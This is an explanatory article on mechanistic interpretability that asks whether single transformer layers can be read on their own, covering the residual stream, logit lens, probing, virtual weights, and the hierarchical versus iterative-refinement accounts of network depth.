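# Can each layer of a transformer be read on its own? Local interpretability and the residual stream

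## How a transformer layer updates the residual stream, and three ways to read a layer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most modern language models, such as those used in ChatGPT and Claude. It consists of a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. Text enters at the bottom, each layer processes it in turn, and a prediction of the next piece of text comes out at the top. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain such predictions from the numbers inside the network. Large models have dozens of layers (GPT-3 has 96), so researchers often study one layer at a time. They disagree about how much they can learn that way without looking at the others.

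At every position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds its output to that vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because all layers communicate through it and it does no processing of its own. Since every layer edits the same vector, a researcher may be able to inspect it after any layer and see how far the computation has got. Whether this works depends on what the researcher hopes to read from the vector.

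### From text to a prediction

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one row of learned numbers for each vocabulary entry, and a token's row becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Older models also add a vector that encodes the position. Most recent models encode position later, inside attention, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods.

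Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and uses vectors of 2,560 numbers. A ten-token prompt therefore produces a grid of vectors with ten columns, one for each token, and 35 rows, one for the embeddings and one for each layer. The vector in each cell is a *state*, the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer.

Each layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which some authors call a feed-forward network. If xₗ₋₁ is the state that enters layer l, the layer computes:

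x′ₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(norm(xₗ₋₁))

xₗ = x′ₗ + MLPₗ(norm(x′ₗ))

The attention term also depends on the states at earlier positions, which the notation omits. The function "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. Early transformers normalised the output of each sublayer, whereas current ones normalise the input, an arrangement called pre-norm (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Pre-norm rescales only the copy of the state that the sublayer reads and leaves the state itself unchanged. Many papers omit normalisation from their equations, although it affects how much each contribution counts later. The total that a layer adds, xₗ − xₗ₋₁, is its *update*, or write.

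Attention uses several heads in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised state at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the normalised states at that position and all earlier ones by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value for each position. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, rescales the results and converts them into weights that sum to one. Finally, it takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the state at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws on, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies from them.

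The MLP multiplies the normalised state by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically with four times as many entries, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (a "neuron"), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The MLP and the normalisation act on each position separately, so only attention moves information between token positions. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next token at "is", so anything about France that affects the prediction must have reached that position through an attention head in some layer.

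After the last layer, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Since the layers only add to the residual stream, the state after any layer equals the embedding plus every attention and MLP output up to that point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treats this sum as central to the field because it splits the computation into contributions from single components. But these contributions depend on each other. The MLP in layer 19 computes its output from a state that layers 1 to 18 helped to make, so a change to layer 5 can alter what layer 19 adds. The sum gives the size and direction of each contribution, but not what a layer needed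 to produce it.

### Features as directions

To interpret a state of 2,560 numbers, most methods look for *features*, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as that the current word names a country or that the text is in French. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of states, and that the state extends further along that direction when the feature is stronger. They can then measure the feature's strength by projecting the state onto its direction. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

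Directions matter more than individual entries of the vector because the residual stream has no special axes. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that interact with it to match, the model would behave identically. We therefore have no reason to expect a single entry, such as the 700th, to mean anything by itself.

A model can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon, like arrows of equal length spaced 72 degrees apart. No two arrows are at right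 angles, so switching on one feature also produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours, which is called interference. If the features seldom occur together, the network can remove most of this interference by subtracting a small amount from each reading and setting anything negative to zero.

Large models probably do something similar, but the evidence is less direct than in the toy case, and Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large models remains a hypothesis. Its best-known sign is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but these can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Barez and colleagues also list representations that no single direction captures, so "features are directions" is best treated as an approximation that holds in many cases.

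Three tools recur in the literature. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the state after one layer. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild a state from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions, in the hope that each entry matches one feature. Zhang and colleagues report that the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the state has dimensions. *Ablation* means removing or neutralising a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average, to see what changes. Patching is similar but substitutes a value from a run on a different prompt. Probes and SAEs describe what a state contains, but testing whether the rest of the network uses that information requires an intervention such as ablation or patching.

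### Three questions and one capital city

People who ask whether a layer "can be read on its own" may have any of three questions in mind:

- Can a researcher decode the state after one layer without looking at other layers?
- Can a researcher explain one layer's update from its input, weights and output alone?
- Do such explanations, taken together, add up to an account of the whole network?

An experiment on capital cities shows that a good decoding result is not enough to draw a conclusion about the whole network.

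In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, for the capital of Poland. They applied the model's unembedding to the state at the last position after each layer, as if the network ended there (a method known as the logit lens). In the first several layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" stood out. After layer 18 the top token was "Poland", and after layer 19 it was "Warsaw". Decoding works in this case, because anyone can tell from the state after layer 18 alone which country the question concerns.

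Layer 19's update also has a fairly good explanation. The switch from country to capital came from the MLP. Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that this MLP had added and inserted it into runs on a meaningless, repeating string of words that included "China", and "Beijing" became the top prediction. The same vector produced Warsaw from Poland and Beijing from China, which suggests an operation like "get the capital". The effect was weaker across their full set of countries. The correct capital moved from about 10th place to about 3rd on average and came first in 21.3% of cases, but in roughly 37% the insertion had no real effect. It also seemed necessary to replace several MLPs at once, those of layers 18 to 23, and Merullo and colleagues think it likely that the model spreads such updates over several layers. "Get the capital" is therefore a fair description of what layer 19 wrote,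 but layer 19 probably doesn't do this job alone.

None of this yet explains how the model answers the question, because the explanation of layer 19 starts with a state that already contains "Poland", at a position where the prompt has a different token. An MLP cannot have moved that information from another position. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) traces how it gets there in GPT-2 Small, a related 12-layer model, using prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". Two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero), attend mainly to the country's name and carry it to the last position. A later MLP can then push the state towards the capital. The two steps are not fully separate, since the head in layer 9 already maps some countries to their capitals by itself. Lv and colleagues also found that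 the final layer tends to suppress the correct answer in every model they examined.

A list of readings for every layer, with "Poland" after one layer and "Warsaw" after the next, can be correct in every entry and still omit the heads that supplied the country, the earlier states those heads read from, and what the last layers did to the answer. Adding an explanation of every update would help only if the explanations also identified which earlier write each layer used. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may also find one real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

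A decoded word may also play no part in the answer. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave Gemma-3-4B the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" is readable at "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the final "is". The researchers edited the residual stream at one position at a time, swapping the direction for one US state with that for another. At the city's position, the edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of prompts. At the last position, it did so in at most 8%, and on the Dallas prompt it made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". The two readings of "Texas" look alike, but the model worked out the capital only from the one at "Dallas". The edit at the last position may have missed the relevant part of the residual stream, since it alters only what the decoder recognises. Copying in the entire residual stream at that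 position from a prompt about Oakland did change the answer from layer 25 on. The position therefore matters by then, though apparently not because of the readable "Texas". The experiment covered one small model and only prompts that it answered correctly.

### Shared coordinates

The Poland experiment assumed that a direction in the state means the same thing at different layers. This assumption, called *shared coordinates*, is separate from the three questions. The unembedding matrix is made to read the state after the final layer, so applying it after layer 18 makes sense only if the direction for "Poland" is the same at both points.

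Layers can be decodable without sharing a format. Suppose a state has two dimensions. After one layer, the horizontal axis represents the country and the vertical axis the language, and the next layer swaps them. A separate decoder for each layer reads both features correctly every time, but a single decoder used for both layers confuses country with language at one of them. So a layer on which a single decoder fails may still be readable, and success with separate decoders does not prove that the layers share a format.

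Real models show some of this drift. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the covariance matrices of states differ more as more layers separate them, and proposes a learned correction for each layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mismatch between intermediate states and the final unembedding "representational drift". The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also has its own matrix for each layer.

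Zahedi and colleagues ran this layer-specific Jacobian lens and the single shared decoder on the same hidden states. On the US prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the state's name among its top five words at the city's position from layer 7 (the median), and the shared decoder only from layer 22. Part of that gap comes from what each method detects rather than from a change of coordinates. The shared decoder detects the next token a position is about to predict, whereas the Jacobian lens also detects what the position passes on to later positions. At "Dallas", the word "Texas" is mostly information for later positions.

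## Two accounts of depth: new representations at each layer, or one state revised in steps

Shared coordinates would be surprising under the oldest account of why neural networks need many layers, the *hierarchical account*. It holds that each layer builds a new, more abstract representation from the previous one, so there is no reason to expect a direction to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. This account came from research on vision and was the usual explanation of deep learning when transformers appeared in 2017. By then, researchers studying a new type of image network had proposed a rival view, *iterative refinement*, in which successive layers improve one estimate held in a common format.

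### From edges to objects

*Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) traces the hierarchical account to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1962 work on the visual cortex. Neurons in early visual areas respond to edges and bars, and neurons further along respond to shapes and then whole objects. The review *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes artificial networks similarly. The first layer typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, the third combines these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of these parts.

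Much of the evidence came from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs and looked for the images that most strongly activated each feature detector. To see which part of an image mattered, they set all other activations in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, back to the pixels. Detectors in layer 2 responded to corners and edges, and those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had detectors for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 for entire objects, such as keyboards, in varied positions. The images that activated one layer-5 detector seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstruction showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

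If every layer works this way, nobody can interpret layer 5 on its own. Its inputs are the outputs of layer 4, so interpreting them requires knowing what layer 4 detects, and so on down to the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus's method also goes back through every lower layer to reconstruct the pattern that a layer-5 detector responds to most strongly.

### BERT and the language-processing pipeline

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next analysed the grammar, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* whether BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words, goes through similar steps.

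Tenney and colleagues froze BERT and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe received a weighted average of the states after each layer, and it learned the weights sₗ together with the task. The sum Σ l·sₗ gives the average depth of the layers the probe relied on. As a second measure, they trained a series of probes that could use only the layers up to a given one, and recorded how much the score improved with each extra layer.

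In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole network. The probes could label most examples correctly using only the first seven layers, although they gave the most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this gap to easy examples that can be labeled from shallow statistics.

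Individual sentences often departed from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers classified "toronto" as a place. Once the probes had identified it as the thing being "smoked", the classification changed to an organisation, which is correct because the word refers to a sports team. This correction wouldn't happen in a strict hierarchy, where higher-level results never change lower-level ones. However, the sequence of probe readings doesn't prove that one result caused the other.

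Later studies further weakened the pipeline account. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT. But when they looked at parts of speech separately, verbs kept getting easier to identify after nouns had levelled off, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the original probing results and concluded that the pipeline lacks conclusive support. They suggest that layer depth may be the wrong way to explain BERT. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reviews work suggesting that abstract linguistic features emerge earlier in newer models such as Llama and OLMo than in older architectures.

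Even a clean pipeline would support only part of the hierarchical account, because it would show the order in which information becomes readable but not whether each layer uses a new format.

### Residual networks that lose layers and still work

The rival account began with residual networks (ResNets), which He and colleagues introduced for image recognition in 2015. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to its input, so yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). Transformers later used the same design.

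In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested what happens when a trained network loses a layer. They compared a 110-layer ResNet, made of 54 blocks, with a 15-layer version of VGG, a conventional network. Both classified small photographs into ten categories. Deleting any layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block of the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one that reduces the image's resolution did modest damage. With ten blocks missing, the ResNet still classified about 80% of images correctly. When Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs of its blocks, errors rose gradually with the amount of shuffling, even though they had not trained the network to tolerate missing or reordered blocks.

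Their explanation starts by substituting one block's equation into the next. For two blocks this gives:

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

Information can pass through each block or bypass it, so a ResNet with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of them, whereas deleting a layer of VGG breaks its only path. Veit and colleagues therefore compare a ResNet to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Most of the paths are also fairly short. In the 54-block network, over 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 blocks.

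Greff and colleagues thought this left open why block 20 still works without block 19 if it relies on features that block 19 computes. Counting paths doesn't explain this, because a path is useful only if every block on it can handle the input it receives. They propose that neighbouring blocks work on the same features. They divide a ResNet into stages, which are groups of blocks that use vectors of the same size. The first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the later blocks improve it. In their account, removing a block does only mild damage because the next block receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features. Shuffling blocks within a stage is mostly harmless because they all read and write the same kind of representation. They accept that a network could still learn to depend on a particular order.

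More formally, let aᵢᵏ be the value of feature i after block k, and Aᵢ the value it is converging to. Greff and colleagues require that the estimate be right on average over the data:

E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

Subtracting this condition for block k − 1 from the one for block k shows that the average update to each feature must also be zero. In a test of the prediction on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet, the average error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block.

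This is limited support, because a block that replaced a feature with an unrelated one would pass the test if the two had the same average. The shrinking spread is suggestive, but any running sum tends to approach its total as more terms go in. A visualisation by Chu, Yang and Tadinada, which Greff and colleagues reproduce, is easier to interpret. In the first block of one stage, three of the nine images that most activated a filter showed light sources and six showed shiny highlights. Two blocks later, eight of the top nine showed highlights. The filter had become more selective, but it still detected the same sort of thing.

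In a ResNet, a change in vector size marks where one stage ends and the next begins. A transformer keeps the same vector size from the first layer to the last, so its design doesn't show whether it has one stage or several.

### Updates that reduce the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more precise meaning. Their derivation concerns the loss, ℒ, a number that measures how wrong a network's prediction is. Suppose a network has n blocks, and block l adds an update Fₗ to the state xₗ₋₁. The final loss is then:

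ℒ(xₙ) = ℒ(xₙ₋₁ + Fₙ)

If the last update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss by its value before the update plus the update's effect along the slope:

ℒ(xₙ) ≈ ℒ(xₙ₋₁) + Fₙ · ∇ℒ(xₙ₋₁)

The gradient ∇ℒ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Expanding ℒ(xₙ₋₁) in the same way brings in the update before, and continuing back to some earlier state xₖ gives:

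ℒ(xₙ) ≈ ℒ(xₖ) + Fₖ₊₁ · ∇ℒ(xₖ) + … + Fₙ · ∇ℒ(xₙ₋₁)

Training reduces the left-hand side, and one way to do so is to make the dot products on the right negative. An update with a negative dot product points at least partly in a direction that lowers the loss. Training therefore encourages each block to act like a step of gradient descent, the procedure that normally adjusts a network's weights, except that here the step changes the state.

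The result is only a tendency. The loss has to fall across all the blocks together, so one block could raise it if later blocks made up for the increase. The approximation also becomes unreliable when updates are large. Finally, the derivation assumes that layers share the same coordinates, since ℒ(xₖ) is the loss from applying the network's final classifier directly to an intermediate state.

Jastrzębski and colleagues then measured the angle between updates and gradients in four kinds of ResNet. On average, every block's update pointed partly in the direction that reduces the loss, and later blocks' updates did so more strongly. But the effect was not large. For the last block of a 110-layer ResNet, the cosine was about −0.1, so the update was about 84 degrees from the direction of steepest descent.

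Early and late blocks also behaved differently. In networks without layers that change the vector size, the first block's update was up to twice as long as the state it was added to, and removing that block ruined the predictions. Most later blocks made small changes, and removing one did little harm. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the early blocks learn new representations and the later ones refine them. The contrast was milder in the standard 110-layer ResNet, apparently because its size-changing layers produced many of the new representations. Transformers have no such layers, so the networks without them are probably the better comparison.

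If the later blocks all refine the state in the same way, they should be able to share one set of weights. Sharing weights alone made the 110-layer network worse. With separate normalisation for each step, the shared version reached a test error of 6.6%, compared with 6.1% for the original, which had three times as many parameters. Jastrzębski and colleagues also ran the last block of a trained network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the state from growing too large. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, and the loss on the full test set increased. The later blocks therefore do similar but not identical work.

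According to *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026), stacking layers with different weights assumes that different levels of abstraction need different operations, while repeating one layer assumes that a single, sufficiently flexible operation is enough. Standard transformers have different weights in each layer, but training may still make some layers behave alike.

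### A state that layers can query and update

Nelson Elhage, who was first author on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describes the transformer for programmers in *Transformers for software engineers*, on Made of Bugs. He treats the state as an opaque data structure, one whose contents a program cannot access directly. A layer can only *query* the state, by taking its dot product with a vector to get a single number, or *update* it, by adding a vector.

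An MLP neuron measures the residual stream along one direction, then adds a fixed vector scaled according to the result. Attention heads and the unembedding also read the residual stream by measuring it along particular directions. In this description, a layer can use information without identifying which earlier layer wrote it. But a measurement is useful only if earlier layers wrote the relevant information along the direction being measured.

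Elhage describes a transformer as having a separate state for each token position, rather than one global state that the layers modify like a shared variable in a program. Each layer produces a new state equal to the old one plus an update. Elhage therefore compares the transformer to a functional program, which computes new values instead of changing old ones in place.

Information can still disappear in practice. A later layer receives only the current total, not earlier versions of it, so a layer can erase a feature by adding its negative. RowanWang (2022), in *Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability*, describes evidence from Anthropic of neurons that seem to do this by detecting a certain direction in the state and writing the opposite direction back.

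Having to erase old values by adding to them may also be a handicap. Highway networks, a close relative of ResNets, can scale down an old value before adding a new one. Greff and colleagues tested both designs as a small part of a language model that reads words letter by letter. Plain addition gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 91.3, only slightly better than the 92.6 of ordinary layers, while the usual highway design reached 79.1. They suggest that the task required the model to replace some features completely while keeping others.

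The query-and-update description fits some transformers better than others. *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) points out that BERT normalises the state itself after each addition, which disrupts the running sum. Some newer designs also depart from plain addition. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reviews designs including LayerScale, which scales each part of an update by a learned amount, and Hyper-Connections, which use several parallel residual streams and learn how to mix them.

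### Predictions, and why both accounts can be right

In their strict forms, the two accounts lead to different expectations:

| Test | Hierarchical account | Iterative refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a middle layer | A decoder made for the last layer fails, because each layer has its own code | The same decoder gives a rough version of the final answer, which improves with depth |
| Skipping a layer | The next layer receives features it cannot use, and performance collapses | The next layer receives a slightly worse estimate, and performance drops a little |
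| Swapping neighbouring layers | Both layers receive the wrong kind of input, and performance collapses | Both layers read and write the same format, so the damage is small |
| Tasks that need several steps | Each step has to follow the one before, and harder problems use more layers | Most layers contribute a little to every problem, with no sharp point at which easy ones finish |

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared expectations like these with the behaviour of language models. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. Few tokens stopped changing early, although simple inputs should do so under the hierarchical account. In deeper Pythia models, each middle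 layer made a smaller change, as if the same work had been divided among more layers.

These results favour small revisions over a new level of abstraction at every layer, but the revisions don't seem to follow a smooth path towards the answer. Neighbouring updates pointed in largely unrelated directions. The part of the prediction error that depends on depth also fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth. In toy networks, Liu and colleagues got this relationship when layers computed separate, noisy approximations of the same transformation and their errors partly cancelled. In fully trained networks that refined their state smoothly, the error fell much faster, in proportion to 1/depth³. Averaging across layers is therefore the likelier explanation, though Liu and colleagues cannot rule out others, and their statistics don't measure what any particular layer does.

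They also allow for a weaker hierarchy, in which groups of layers have different functions but the layers within a group do similar work. As an example, they gave a larger Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted the representation of the landmark's name. They then restored one state at a time and checked whether "Seattle" became likely again. Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that seemed to gather information about the Space Needle and a later one that seemed to extract the city at the word "downtown".

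Greff and colleagues had proposed a similar compromise for image networks, in which layers within a stage refine a representation and each new stage forms a new level of abstraction. They note that the hierarchical account never strictly required one level per layer, because computing a single concept may take many steps. Their evidence contradicts only the assumption that each layer forms a new level.

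The two accounts are compatible because a representation's format and content can change independently. When GPT-2 went from "Poland" to "Warsaw", the same decoder could read both words, so they shared a format. But the model computed the capital from the country, and the order of those steps mattered. More abstract content can also use the shared format. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that middle layers turn information about individual tokens into representations of rules that depend less on the particular words.

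Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, found both patterns in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Probes trained on one layer transferred better to later layers than to earlier ones, which suggests that the models keep existing features readable while adding new ones. Balef and colleagues also built a model that applies a single layer repeatedly, and it performed about as well as a six-layer model while using 20% as many parameters. But swapping layers harmed the tabular models they studied more than it harms language models, so layers that do overlapping work can still depend on their order.

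## What adding to a shared state guarantees, and what it does not

Iterative refinement depends on a common format, because a later layer can improve an estimate only if the directions in the state still mean what they meant when an earlier layer wrote it. Every layer adds to the same vector, so a write can reach every later layer directly. But this doesn't guarantee that a given direction keeps its meaning, or that a researcher can predict what happens when one write changes.

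### Links between any two layers

The architectural argument comes mainly from Elhage and colleagues. Each sublayer starts by multiplying the state by a matrix (its read) and ends by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the state (its write). Later layers add other vectors to the state, but they don't transform the ones already in it. If we set normalisation aside for now, we can therefore connect any two MLPs by multiplying the earlier one's write matrix by the later one's read matrix:

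V = W_read (later) · W_write (earlier)

Elhage and colleagues call the entries of such a product *virtual weights*. Each column of the write matrix is the vector one neuron adds, and each row of the read matrix is the direction one neuron measures. The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product of the earlier neuron's column and the later neuron's row. If the earlier neuron writes (0, 1, 0) and the later one measures along (1, 1, 0), the virtual weight is 1. If the later neuron measures along (1, 0, 0) instead, the virtual weight is 0 and the write has no direct effect on that neuron. The calculation is the same for neighbouring layers and for layers 40 apart. An attention head has separate read matrices for its queries, keys and values, so three sets of virtual weights connect each earlier component to it.

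In a model with attention heads but no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could go further and split the entire computation into paths. They froze each head's attention weights at their values from one run, which leaves only matrix multiplications. If A₁ and A₂ stand for what the heads in two layers do, the model computes:

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

The term I is the path straight from the embedding to the unembedding. It can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A₁ and A₂ are the heads in each layer acting alone, and A₂A₁ is a second-layer head moving information that a first-layer head already moved. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. Twelve such layers would have 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion.

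The expansion is also limited because the frozen attention weights depend on what earlier layers wrote. It doesn't work for MLPs at all, because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work.

Elhage and colleagues also compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory. A head typically writes to only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can use separate parts of the space and never interact. What they write stays there until another component removes it. But the space is crowded. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below have about 100 MLP neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, and so do the layers above. Elhage and colleagues expected the residual stream vector at that point to be unusually hard to interpret, which is a major reason they studied virtual weights instead. Their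 framework therefore supports studying pairs of components more than decoding one state at a time.

Adding to a shared vector gives layers a shared space, but they could use many codes within it, and virtual weights work whatever the code. Suppose layer 3 writes "France" along a direction that only layer 9 measures, and layer 5 writes it along a different direction that only the unembedding measures. Both are in the same vector, but a decoder built for one would miss the other. Chris Olah describes something similar in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal notes. A model may have separate features for "this token is France", "the previous token was France" and "say France next". Olah expects the directions of these features to be related by linear transformations, but they are still different directions.

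### A transformer written by hand

Shared coordinates are easy to arrange when a person chooses the weights. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for encoding algorithms directly in a transformer. In the ideal case, each layer has its own coordinates, which no other layer changes. These start at zero, so adding a value to one sets it to that value. The network then reads like a straight-line program, a list of assignments with no loops or branches in which each line sets a new variable. A researcher could stop after any layer and read every variable set so far.

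*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) contains a construction close to this, for a transformer that adds numbers. Its input vectors hold the digits and leave several coordinates empty, including ones for provisional sums and carries. Four attention heads compute values for some of these coordinates, and the residual connection adds them in. The MLP then fills in others.

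A trained model with 100 neurons per dimension doesn't have enough empty coordinates for this. The architecture also doesn't require layers to preserve what is already there. Yang and colleagues also list a construction called "Cancel Residual", which builds an MLP f′ with f′(x) + x = f(x) for a chosen function f. The MLP computes the new state minus the old one, so adding its output to the old state replaces that state completely.

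A layer doesn't need an unusually large MLP to replace the old state with a new one. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and two neurons per dimension are enough to reproduce the old state and subtract it. MLPs typically have four neurons per dimension, which would leave half of them to write the new state. Normalisation complicates the subtraction, but without it a single layer could change the format of everything in the state. If trained layers share coordinates, it must be because training favours this.

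### What it costs to turn the state

The skip path carries the old state past each layer unchanged, so a layer that adds nothing leaves every direction as it was. This makes a shared format the default. Changing the format requires an update, and we can calculate how large that update must be.

Suppose a layer rotates the whole state by an angle t without changing its length, r. The old state and the new one are two equal sides of a triangle, and the update is the third side. Its length is:

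2r sin(t/2)

Turning the state by 90 degrees takes an update 1.41 times as long as the state, while turning it by 9 degrees takes one only 0.16 times as long. But ten consecutive layers that each turn a direction by 9 degrees in the same plane turn it by 90 degrees in total. A decoder made for the starting layer would pick up the feature at 99% strength after one layer (the cosine of 9 degrees), at 71% after five and not at all after ten. A direction can therefore mean nearly the same thing in neighbouring layers but not in distant ones. How far directions drift in this way in trained models has to be measured.

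Changing the code for a single feature takes an even smaller update. If the feature accounts for 5% of the state's length, a layer can move it to a perpendicular direction by subtracting the old component and adding an equally long new one. This update is only about 7% as long as the state (5% times the square root of 2). The skip path therefore does little to stop a layer from recoding one feature, although recoding everything at once would take a large update.

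For the same reason, the angle between successive states is weak evidence about how they encode information. Liu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia-410m turned the state by small angles. Those layers may have added new information in a fixed code, moved old information to new directions, or both.

### Linear in what?

The residual stream is a sum of all the updates so far, each with a weight of one, so it is linear in the updates. But each update depends nonlinearly on the ones before it. For this reason, John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, rejects a common, stronger version of the architectural argument, which holds that the residual stream is linear and that this justifies methods such as the logit lens.

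Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the state after some layer, as people do when they steer a model towards a topic. If the later updates stayed the same, the final state would be the old one plus v. In practice they change as well:

new state = old state + v + the changes in all later updates

Those changes depend on the MLPs' nonlinear functions, normalisation and attention, which also uses information from other token positions. Hewitt considers the first two the main causes.

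An example with a three-coordinate state shows the problem. The state starts as (1, 0, 0). Layer A adds (0, 1, 0), which gives (1, 1, 0). Layer B adds (0, 0, 1), but only if the first two coordinates sum to more than 1.5. They sum to 2, so the final state is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting A's update from the final state gives (1, 0, 1) as the predicted result without A. But if we remove A and run the network again, the first two coordinates sum to only 1, so B adds nothing and the final state is (1, 0, 0).

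The sum correctly gives A's direct contribution as (0, 1, 0), but removing A subtracts (0, 1, 1) because B depended on A. Removing B subtracts (0, 0, 1). If we credited each layer with everything lost when it is removed, we would count the third coordinate twice.

The virtual weight between A and B shows that A can influence B, but not whether B needs A on a particular input. B reads along (1, 1, 0), so its virtual weight with A's write is 1. If the state had started as (2, 0, 0), the virtual weight would have been the same, but B would have added its vector with or without A. Finding out whether B needs A therefore requires running the network on that input.

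Hewitt also argues that this kind of linearity does not depend on skip connections. In a network without them, each layer's output replaces the state, but we can still write the final state as a weighted sum of all layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last output and zero on the others. He says that every neural network is linear by that standard.

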